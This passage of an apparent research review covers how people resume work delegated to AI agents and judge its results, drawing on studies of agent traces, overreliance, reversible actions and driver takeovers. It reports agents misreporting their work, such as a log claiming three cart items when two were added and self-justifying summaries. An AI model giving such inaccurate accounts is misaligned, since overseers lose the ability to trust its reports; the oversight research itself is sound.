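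But the formula can't reliably predict how long the developer will need to resume. In the 2007 model, response time is proportional to e^(−activation), so retrieving the goal would take 22 times as long after eight hours as after one minute. Monk and colleagues' curve, extended to eight hours, gives a resumption lag of 3.0 seconds, only about 1.7 times the lag after a minute. The two calculations come from the same line of research and agree well enough over a few seconds, but at eight hours their estimates of the slowdown differ by a factor of 13. A 3-second lag might be right for pressing the next button on a video recorder, but it can't be right for recalling why a company is replacing its database and which compromises it would accept.

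The formula ignores sleep, so it may be too pessimistic about overnight gaps. Michael Scullin and Mark McDaniel found in 2010 that people became worse at remembering to carry out an intention after 12 hours awake, but not much worse after 12 hours that included a night's sleep.

The short experiments are better evidence of how well people detect changes than of how much time a change list saves after a night. People who miss nearly half the changes made during an absence of two minutes or less are unlikely to do better after fourteen hours, and replaying fourteen hours has the same weakness as replaying two minutes. The time savings are harder to extrapolate because the participants had only a handful of changes to find on a familiar map. They also worked towards goals set by the experimenters, which they could check against simple instructions, whereas someone who delegates their own project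 has to remember what they wanted from it.

### How programmers resume their work

Studies of programmers come closer to real absences. *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks* (Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber, 2011) analysed 10,000 recorded sessions of 86 programmers and surveyed 414. Programmers started editing within a minute of returning in only about a tenth of the sessions. They usually looked at other parts of the code first to rebuild the context. These delays are much longer than the few seconds measured in the laboratory, although the recordings don't separate time spent remembering from time spent working out something new.

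The programmers had developed their own reminders. They went back to the last place they had edited, reread notes, or looked through the history of changes. Some deliberately left an error that would stop the code from running, so they would have to notice the unfinished part when they came back.

An agent can destroy such cues by accident. If a programmer leaves a deliberate error in the evening, an agent that repairs failing code will probably have removed it by morning. The code the programmer last edited may also have moved to another file. Reminders that depend on the state of the work are therefore unreliable when something else is changing that work, so an interface needs to store them separately.

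Parnin and Robert DeLine tested automatic reminders in *Evaluating cues for resuming interrupted programming tasks* (2010). They first surveyed 371 developers, who reported relying heavily on notes. In a laboratory experiment, they then compared note-taking with two kinds of automatic cue. One summarized which parts of the program the developer had worked on, and the other showed snippets of the code in the order the developer had worked on them. Developers with either cue completed their tasks at twice the success rate of those with only notes. They strongly preferred the chronological snippets.

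This is the best evidence that software can help people resume complicated work, but a list of an agent's actions may not have the same effect. The cues could bring back memories because they showed developers their own actions. Developers have no memories of what an agent did while they were away, so they have to understand each entry from scratch. An interface should therefore show the user's last actions before leaving separately from the agent's actions since then.

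### What to save and what to show

The theory and the programmer studies suggest saving four things when the user leaves: the goal, the last decision, any open questions and the next step. The example below assumes that the company in the overnight run wants to stop using its old database before the licence expires.

| Item | Saved at 18:00 | Shown at 08:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Get billing off the old database before the licence runs out on the 30th. Customers mustn't notice" | The same words, unedited |
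| Last decision | "Copy everything first and tidy up later, so we can go back if it breaks" | The decision, and whether the agent kept to it |
| Open questions | "Does anyone still use the invoices from before 2019?" | The user's question, followed by any that the agent has added |
| Next step | "Compare ten invoices with part-refunds by hand" | The step, and anything in the run that affects it |

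The goal should be in the user's own words because a cue works by connecting to what the person was thinking when they left. A paraphrase by the agent would be a weaker cue and could mislead. An agent that has moved the data but left the old database running might describe the goal as "migrate the billing data", which would make the job look finished. The user's sentence includes the deadline, which helps them decide when to shut down the old database.

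Much of this information already exists. The instructions to the agent usually state the task, and the software can record which files and messages the user looked at last. The software is less likely to have the reasons, limits and doubts that the user didn't think worth typing. An interface could ask one short question when the user starts a long run, such as "What will you check first when you come back?" Answering would take perhaps 20 seconds. The experiment with warnings indicates that this would be wasted effort before a 30-second interruption, but it could easily be worthwhile if it saves a few minutes the next morning.

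It seems sensible to show a returning user the goal before the list of changes, because they need the goal to judge which changes matter. The other three items can follow in the order of the table, so that each helps the user recall the next. No experiment has tested this order with people returning to an agent's work.

The saved next step needs checking before the user follows it. In the laboratory game, the next move was as good after the interruption as before, but an agent may have made the planned step unnecessary, impossible or more urgent. The developer planned to compare ten invoices with part-refunds, and since then the agent has changed how the service rounds part-refunds and switched off the test that checks them. Showing the planned step beside those two entries would connect the developer's concern with the evidence from the run.

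People also return with some intentions that they can't act on until later. Psychologists call remembering to do something at the right time prospective memory, and *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends the theory of goals to cover it. In the air traffic control experiment, students failed to carry out a deferred handoff of an aircraft 31% of the time, whether or not anyone had interrupted them. If the developer meant to warn the accounts department before switching on the new database, they may read a reminder in the 08:00 report and forget it by noon, so the reminder should appear again beside the switch.

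## How well people judge an AI agent's finished work

Once users know what an agent did and remember what they wanted, they have to decide whether to accept the result. In several user studies of this decision from 2026, some researchers counted how many errors people caught, while others timed people as they looked up facts about a run or asked them how well they felt they understood it. An interface can make people faster and more comfortable without helping them catch more errors, so it matters which improvement a study reports.

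### Small errors in a long trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. All participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses websites for its user and displays a trace with its plan, each action, short summaries and screenshots.

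In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once, because the researchers wanted to see how people review work while multitasking.

| Job | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 12 | 10 |

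Participants could step in and correct the agent at any time, so these are the errors that remained after human review. In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

The aquarium errors were harder to spot because most came from assumptions. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

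Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. This saves time and catches absurd results, but it can miss plausible errors, such as an estimated ticket price that looks much like a real one. Some had doubts but didn't follow them up. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

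Participants also changed their minds about what counted as correct. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes but considered that good enough. A program that checks results against the original instructions would have marked this as a failure.

Errors in an AI system's work can go unnoticed until after the work is published. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies real incidents, describes a firm that published work containing errors from a GPT-4o tool chain. An academic outside the firm found them. Surveys of users will tend to miss errors that users don't notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 14 to 17 people rated each of 23 kinds of failure. Fifteen of 17 had experienced an agent agreeing with them too readily, but only one of 14 had experienced an agent exposing information. People reported more experience with the kinds of failure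 they considered easy to notice. Exposed information may be rarer, but users would also be less likely to find out about it.

### Flowchart, cited text or list of requirements

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter ways to present a run. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, imagined returning to a completed task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited text justified the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. The full trace was also always available.

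| Format | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The apparent lead of the list of requirements rests on a small sample, since the percentages for wrong answers imply only 23 judgements per format. The top and bottom rows differ by six correct judgements (15 against 9). Each format also had its own three tasks, so the list's tasks may have been easier. The times include thinking aloud, which slows people down.

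People with the list went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited text, so some of the list's advantage may come from the extra checking it prompted. Participants' rankings are consistent with this, since they liked the list best on average but found the full trace most helpful for checking an answer. One participant valued the list because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two formats made the result look more certain than it was.

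### Why a reasonable process proves little

When participants overrelied on the agent, meaning they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that its process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

A sensible process is weak evidence because wrong answers usually have one too. Suppose 60% of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs with right answers and 90% of the runs with wrong ones. After seeing a reasonable process, a reviewer should raise the probability that the answer is right from 60% to

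0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90) = 61%

Suppose the reviewer instead checks one fact that holds for every right answer but only half of the wrong ones. If the fact holds, the probability that the answer is right rises to 75%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the check is more useful than reading through the plan, even if the check covers much less of the run.

Language models are good at producing plausible plans, and many errors occur when the agent carries them out. For example, it may open the right page but read the wrong row. In a flowchart, the box "compare ticket prices" looks the same whether or not the agent read the right row, which could explain why people with the flowchart accepted the most wrong answers. Reading the process can still reveal a missing step. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had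 a child, as the task required.

Supporting evidence could have the same effect as a reasonable process. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because every criterion came with a screenshot, and some didn't open all the screenshots. A plan to copy the data, compare the totals and run the tests would look reasonable to the developer reviewing the overnight run, whether or not the agent had broken the rounding of part-refunds.

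### More confidence, but no more errors caught

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best parts of the three formats. The new interface listed requirements and assumptions below the agent's answer and linked each one to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could browse the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

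The researchers report effects as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data, corrected for small samples. They count 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
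| Confidence in all judgements, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The improvement in accuracy was two judgements, from 35 correct out of 48 with the ordinary trace to 37 with the new interface. We can calculate from the published averages that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The only difference was that those with the ordinary trace also rejected two right answers. The new interface therefore didn't help participants as a group catch more errors.

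The new interface also seems to have made people's confidence less informative. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer gave an average confidence of 5.0 if it was right and 3.6 if it was wrong, so low confidence was a useful sign that the answer might be wrong. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 for right answers and 4.8 for wrong ones.

These results are uncertain. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for confidence in wrong answers only just excludes it. Both intervals treat the judgements as independent, although the same people made several of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

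Green check marks may be part of the explanation. The interface marked each requirement with a green check if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted this, and a yellow question mark if it was unknown. The researchers placed the marks by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green check even if the agent wrongly claimed in its trace to have met it. A user could easily think that somebody had verified the claim. One participant said the marks made the system seem completely certain.

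The researchers suspect that the marks raised confidence, but they didn't test a version without them. A safer design would reserve the green check for requirements that an independent comparison had confirmed, and label everything else "reported by the agent". In the failed pizza order, "three items added" would have had that label and no green check.

Participants tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Starting with easy checks is sensible, but when the work passes several of them, people can become confident in parts that nobody has examined.

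The study's results also apply less well to a real product because the marks and highlights were made by hand, and software that produced them automatically would make mistakes. The runs came from older models, GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. Current agents probably make fewer of these errors, but people may well catch a smaller share of those that remain, since half the answers in the third study were wrong and the participants knew that their job was to judge them.

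Even imperfect review is useful. If an agent were wrong 10% of the time, and people accepted every right answer and 11 out of 24 wrong ones, about 5% of the accepted answers would be wrong, half the rate without review. But a user who has reviewed everything carefully may believe the rate is close to zero.

### What a clearer display improves

Suh and colleagues studied people who use agents for research, where there is often no known answer to compare a result with. Their 12 interviewees typically spent from half an hour to more than two hours making sense of a run, and all struggled to reconstruct what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another caught a single faulty condition in the code that invalidated a whole experiment, but only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious.

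Their program, Atlas, displays a run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Branches show which options the agent pursued, deferred or rejected, and the reasons it recorded for each rejection. To test Atlas, the researchers asked 14 people for two research questions each and had an agent work on each one. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 outputs, such as papers, hypotheses and experiments. Each participant spent 20 minutes reviewing one run in Atlas and 20 minutes on the other in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer.

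| Median rating | Chat and file viewer | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the agent's decisions | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Making sense of its outputs | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload, from 0 to 20 | 12.0 | 8.8 |

The chat log contained the same pursued, deferred and rejected options as the tree, but participants often didn't scroll through it to find them. The improvement therefore came from making the options easier to see. Eight participants used the rejected and deferred options as a list of things to try next, which is useful even when the agent has made no mistakes.

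All of these results are self-reports. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether Atlas helps people verify a run more accurately. Participants could easily tell which interface was the new one, which may have influenced their ratings. Some also found the two interfaces equally useful for deciding whether findings contradicted one another or addressed the research goal, the questions closest to judging whether the work is right.

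In a follow-up, six participants used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. However, two participants looked for the reasoning behind a branch and couldn't find it. A tree can show only the choices that the software recorded as choices, so a limit of 20 samples written into the code might never appear as a branch.

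*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) did measure performance, but on an easier task. The paper's interface visually separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, and shows how long each part of the run took. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, using AgentGUI for one and an existing dashboard for the other. They were asked, for example, how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. With AgentGUI, they took an average of 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard.

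One participant scored 50% with the dashboard and the other seven averaged about 84%, so the difference in accuracy depends partly on one person's score. Because the participants received guidance on where to find the information, the experiment measured how quickly people can look up a fact when they know what they are looking for, and nobody had to judge whether the agent's work was right.

Quick lookups are still useful. If each one saves 55 seconds, a developer who checks 20 statements in a summary would save about 18 minutes, and might check more statements as a result. But the developer would have to choose the right statements to check.

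### Where checking breaks down

A larger study shows how often people check the wrong thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a built-in check in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the check but had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

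Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. When they failed, it was rarely because they had done nothing. The researchers followed each case through the stages needed to find and repair the defect.

| Stage | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| Silent defect present | 71 |
| Participant did more than the required check | 65 |
| Participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
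| The examination produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect without passing through all these stages. The largest drop, 25 cases, came between the second and third rows. Those participants mostly reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its work without telling it what to look for. In about two thirds of missed defects, the participant never examined a risk specific to the task. In another five cases, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen.

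One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. The developer in the overnight run had planned a similar check, comparing by hand ten invoices that included part-refunds. This is a better check than rerunning all the active tests, because it could fail if the agent had made the mistake the developer was worried about.

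Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. These results are worrying because agents let people produce code they couldn't have written and may not be able to judge.

The 39% figure doesn't apply to agents' work in general. The rate varied from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the refund task. The researchers had planted the defects, and some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered. Other conditions made defects easier to catch. Participants reviewed one function at a time, minutes after requesting it themselves, whereas the developer has 37 changed files to review after fourteen hours away.

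### Confidence is a poor guide

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Halfway through the session, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, but their confidence hardly changed in the second half.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.1 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. The ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's usual rating, since people may use the scale differently. Asking users "Did you check this more or less carefully than usual?" might therefore be more informative than asking "Are you sure?"

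Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded typing, eye movements and heart rate. People who caught a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Those who caught it also spent almost twice as long on the task, though some of that time probably went into the repair. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably show who was checking well, so software can't yet use these signals to detect when a reviewer has stopped paying attention.

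Confidence was just as uninformative in an experiment with 86 programmers. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition is false. Coding agents can offer assertions as evidence that their work is right. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

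One incorrect assertion, meant to check a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, looked plausible but failed when an element occurred twice in the first list. To notice this, a reviewer had to think of a list with duplicates, much as participants in the refund task had to think of a refund. Older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote the assertions. Their age matters less here than it would in a test of AI ability, because the experiment measured how well people recognise a plausible mistake.

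### Explanations and original evidence

Having the AI explain its work can make people more trusting without making them more accurate. Kaufman and colleagues added plain-English comments to some of the assertions and found no overall benefit. Comments that described the assertion poorly led to lower accuracy than good ones, yet they raised confidence to 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 when there was no comment.

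*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with original evidence. Participants checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI-written explanation of the answer. Participants with the paragraphs or the explanation took less time than those with the full article. Those with the paragraphs judged the facts about as well as those with the full article, but those with the explanation were less likely to detect errors. There was some evidence that this problem was worse for complex answers.

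The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, so the explanations were closer to advocacy than to a neutral check. Many agents' summaries have a similar bias, since the agent is explaining why its own work is complete. The paragraphs probably helped because participants could compare the claim with the source directly. For an agent's run, the equivalent would be the relevant lines of the record or the actual invoices.

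The evidence on other interventions is mixed. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions or estimated numbers from images with an AI's help. The researchers tested a permanent warning, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but generally did not make people better at accepting good advice while rejecting bad advice. Reducing overreliance is not enough by itself, because a warning that made people reject all advice would also do that. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or after ignoring it when it was right.

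### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes users think about a decision before they can continue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such steps reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people disliked the most effective ones.

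Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on AI plans with 214 people. Participants reviewed a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to consider what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

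The group that looked for assumptions had the lowest rate of overreliance, but the difference was significant only when compared with the "what if" group. It was not significant when compared with the group that had no prompt, which is the comparison that matters most to a designer. Participants rated the "what if" prompt as more helpful, although that group had the highest overreliance. Here too, a designer who relied on users' opinions would probably choose the wrong version.

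When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions prompt appeared to reduce accuracy, with odds of a correct judgement 0.45 times those without a prompt. But the adjusted results reverse the unadjusted order of all four groups, as well as which tasks were harder. The statistical model may have counted errors as successes, in which case the adjusted analysis would be good evidence for the prompt. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak support for forcing people to think about assumptions.

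Seeing an agent fail can also make people check more carefully, but perhaps not for long. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so this is only a hint that one success is enough to restore trust.

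Results improved more clearly between the two halves of the study. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about equally often in both halves, but more of the later checks led them to recognise the defect. Feedback on their earlier solutions may have taught them what to look for, and one participant said it made them suspect a trap. Practice could also explain the improvement, because the study had no group without feedback for comparison.

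Another option is to add a second human reviewer, but this would probably help least on the hardest tasks, where help is most needed. If two people worked independently and each was as likely to fix a defect as the participants were, at least one of them would fix the refund error 94% of the time. On the hardest task, where one person succeeded 8% of the time, at least one of the two would succeed only 15% of the time.

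Software can do some of the checking before the user returns. Zhao and colleagues had small AI models produce 15 documents from a synthetic patient's medical files. A larger model audited the results and sent the small model back to work if something was missing. In 50 runs per small model, one audit raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for one of them and from 92% to 98% for the strongest of them. The scoring program checked only whether the documents existed, so a person would still have had to judge whether they were correct.

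None of these experiments required people to test an agent's finished work against independent evidence before accepting it. For the overnight run, an interface could show the developer an old invoice with a part-refund and have the developer predict the new total before seeing the one the new system calculates. Making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong is harder to do absent-mindedly than clicking "approve". Each invoice would take perhaps a minute, so this check would make sense only for the few results where an error would be serious. The interface would also have to select a suitable invoice, and the refund task suggests that this choice matters more than the number of invoices checked.

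## Giving control back

A developer who has read the summary, checked some invoices and found a problem still has to act on it. The agent may have kept working in the meantime, so the developer first chooses what it should do while they catch up.

### What the system does while the person catches up

A system can continue as before, continue with only reversible actions, pause, or move to a safe state, where it can wait without causing further harm.

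Letting the system continue as before suits a user who is only checking on work that is going well. If something has gone wrong, later actions may build on the error, and the user will have more to read. The agent in the overnight run logged 1,200 actions in 14 hours. At that rate, a developer who spent half an hour catching up would then have about 43 new actions to review.

Restricting the agent to reversible actions requires a way to identify them. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) define five classes of action in *Can You Undo It?* and suggest a policy for each. The examples here apply them to the billing service.

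| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading an invoice | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Renting a server that the company can cancel for a small fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Changing who has access to the database | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Emailing a supplier | Never act alone |

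They applied such a policy to recorded runs of older agents, requiring approval for any action in the last three classes. Only 119 of 770 successful ordinary runs would have needed no approval. An agent limited to reversible actions would therefore soon have to wait for its user in most jobs of this kind, unless it had other work to do.

Deciding which class a tool belongs in is also a matter of judgement. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the original ones, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less reversible class. Treating an unfamiliar action as irreversible is safer, and their software does this by default.

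A car can't simply pause on a motorway, even if pausing seems safer still. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, UN Regulation 157 requires the car to begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows down until the driver takes over or it comes to a stop. It is meant to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

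At a speed *v* and a constant deceleration *a*, stopping takes *v*/*a* seconds and *v*²/(2*a*) metres. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) needs 9 seconds and 163 metres. It has already covered 361 metres during the 10 seconds of waiting. The car must therefore be able to drive itself for 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after it signals for a person to take over. A system that stops working when it sends that signal can't reach a safe state by itself.

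A car stopped in a motorway lane can still be hit from behind, so the manoeuvre minimises risk but doesn't eliminate it, and a car that can reach the hard shoulder is safer there. Even so, stopping can be better than involving the driver. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites two studies that recommend stopping the car without issuing a takeover request in situations where drivers could hardly regain stable control.

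A pause can also be dangerous for an agent's work. If the agent stops after moving half of the company's programs to the new database, each database will receive only some of the new invoices. To avoid stopping halfway without a plan, as the night crew did at Texas City, an agent should divide its work into steps that each end in a state where it can wait. It should finish the current step before pausing, unless that step is causing the harm. For the billing service, a safe state might be the old database serving customers, the new one switched off and all outgoing messages on hold. This state is safe only until the old database's licence expires on the 30th.

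### Checking that the person is ready

The simplest readiness check is a button press, but it shows only that the person is willing to press the button. Many cars hand over control as soon as the driver steers or brakes. Pampel, Large and colleagues point out in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop* that this leaves drivers to judge their own readiness. Drivers may judge it badly, as Lu, Coster and de Winter's participants apparently did.

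A camera can check whether a driver is looking at the road. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which, for one part, the automation switched off whenever a driver had looked away for 10 seconds. By the third switch-off, about half of the drivers had learned to keep it on by facing forwards. This may be good for safety, but once drivers know the rule, their gaze is weaker evidence that they are following the traffic. Checking whether a user has scrolled to the end of an agent's report has the same weakness.

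Heart rate is harder to fake, but it reacts too slowly. In *Effect of Cognitive Load on Drivers' State and Task Performance*, Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues (2021) gave drivers memory tasks of varying difficulty before a 10-second handover. Heart rate during those 10 seconds did not indicate how mentally loaded the drivers had been.

In read-back, a simple form of the two-way questioning used at shift changes, the person repeats the key facts. This can catch a misheard number or a skipped line. But a developer can repeat that one test is turned off, especially if the sentence is still on the screen, without realising that customers may get the wrong refunds.

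Questions about the system's current state require more of the person taking over. An interface could hide the summary and ask which invoices might be wrong if the new database went live now. If there were three questions with four options each, someone guessing would get all three right about once in 64 attempts. Experimenters have used such questions to measure drivers' awareness, but using them to decide whether someone may take over an agent's work is an extrapolation.

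Questions can miss a problem if the system's own information is wrong. The day board operator at Texas City could have correctly answered that the instrument showed 97% without knowing how much liquid was in the tower. The questions also cover only what their author thought of. If the agent writes them, it will probably leave out whatever it left out of its summary.

No check should delay a person who wants to stop the system. A driver may need to brake before a camera confirms that they are paying attention, and a developer who sees the agent deleting invoices shouldn't have to pass a quiz first. An interface can let the user stop the system immediately and require a quiz only before they restart the work or approve something irreversible.

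### Having control and controlling well

People who pass a readiness check may still perform poorly at first. Merat and colleagues measured how drivers steered in the first minute after a simulated car returned control to them. Each of the 37 drivers they analysed completed two drives. In one, the automation switched off every six minutes, and in the other it switched off when the driver looked away.

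Drivers made few steering corrections in the first 10 seconds, then suddenly made many more. Their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds, however the automation had switched off. At 70 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. The driver was fully in control, by any legal or technical definition, for most of those seconds.

Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers regained control better when the car returned it at predictable intervals. Drivers' gaze was steadier after these predictable switches, but the steering evidence is weaker. How much the cars wandered in their lanes did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Drivers did make significantly more steering corrections after the predictable switch, which the researchers interpret as a sign of better control. The comparison also mixes predictability with attention, since the unpredictable switch happened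 only to drivers who were already looking away. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017) adds that the car gave no takeover request, which may have made the first 40 seconds worse.

Pampel and colleagues tested whether longer notice helps drivers take back control. Sixteen drivers sat in a simulated traffic jam moving at 40 mph, sometimes playing Tetris on a tablet, and got either 5 or 50 seconds' notice. They could not take over early. The jam cleared just before they regained control, so they had to speed up. Over the next minute they averaged 63.9 mph after the long notice and 60.7 mph after the short one, though most of the gap had closed by the end of the minute. Longer notice seems to have helped them adapt to the new traffic sooner, but it made no significant difference to where they looked.

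It also had no clear effect on how well they kept to their lane. Oddly, drivers who had not been playing took longer to settle, up to 25 seconds after the short notice, while those who had been playing showed no such delay. The game may have kept the players alert, or the other drivers may have tried to take over early by turning the wheel. The experiment had only 16 drivers, too few to establish the cause.

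Later estimates of how long drivers take to settle vary widely. Melnicuk and colleagues found that lane position on a motorway settled 13 seconds after an easy memory task, 17 seconds after a harder one and 22 seconds after the hardest. Speed and distance to the car ahead did not settle within the minute they measured. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* combines data from 704 takeovers in a simulated city and finds that steering and speed settled within 8 to 10 seconds, but the last period it compares began 12 seconds after the takeover, so it could not have detected settling as late as the 35 to 40 seconds that Merat and colleagues found. It also cites an experiment in which about a quarter of drivers strayed from their lane for more than 10 seconds per minute and kept doing so for over five minutes.

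Letting drivers choose when to take back control seems to help. Eriksson analysed the drivers who had taken up to 25.7 seconds to respond when nothing was urgent. They stayed as close to the centre of the lane as in ordinary manual driving, but they moved the steering wheel more throughout the 20 seconds measured, which suggests that they were working harder for the same result.

Because control improves over half a minute or so, a car could return it in stages. Melnicuk and colleagues suggest, but did not test, leaving lane-keeping or automatic distance control on for longer if the driver has been under a heavy mental load, and then handing over the rest gradually. The driver may not know which parts of the driving the car is still doing, so a staged transfer needs a display that makes this obvious.

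Agents make it easy to separate the stages by consequence. A returning user could first read and ask questions, then correct files, and only later approve messages, payments and deletions. Developers probably face the same general problem as drivers, because a developer who has just clicked "take over" has all the necessary permissions but may still misunderstand the job. However, the time a driver's steering takes to settle doesn't indicate how long each stage should last. An interface could hold the first few irreversible actions for ten minutes so the developer can cancel them after learning more.

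### Answering queued decisions

A user who takes over a finished or paused run often has questions from the system to answer. In AgentClick, the review interface by Zhuang and colleagues, the agent submits a proposal when it reaches a consequential step and waits for the user's response. The user can approve the proposal, edit it, delete parts or ask for one paragraph to be rewritten. An email goes out only after the user confirms it.

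One AgentClick example shows why an agent's question needs context. An agent planning to train an image classifier asked in the terminal which of two software frameworks to use, without showing the later steps. AgentClick showed the whole plan as a series of cards before work began, and the user added instructions to two of them, such as how often to save progress.

Each item in a decision queue should therefore show which work is waiting for the decision, when the user has to answer, and what will happen if they don't answer by then. Listing items in order of arrival can mislead the user, because the answer to an early question may depend on a problem the agent ran into later.

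### Undoing actions

A checkpoint is a saved state that the user can return to. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves one before each message from the user and keeps file snapshots for the latest 100. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both.

These options correspond to a distinction in *Revisable by Design* (2026) between what an agent has in its context and what it has changed in the world. Restoring only the files leaves a conversation that describes edits that no longer exist. Restoring only the conversation removes the agent's memory of actions whose effects remain, so an agent restored to 01:50 might resend an email it sent at 01:52. Waghmare and Sufi mention a tool, ACRFence, that records irreversible effects to prevent such repeats.

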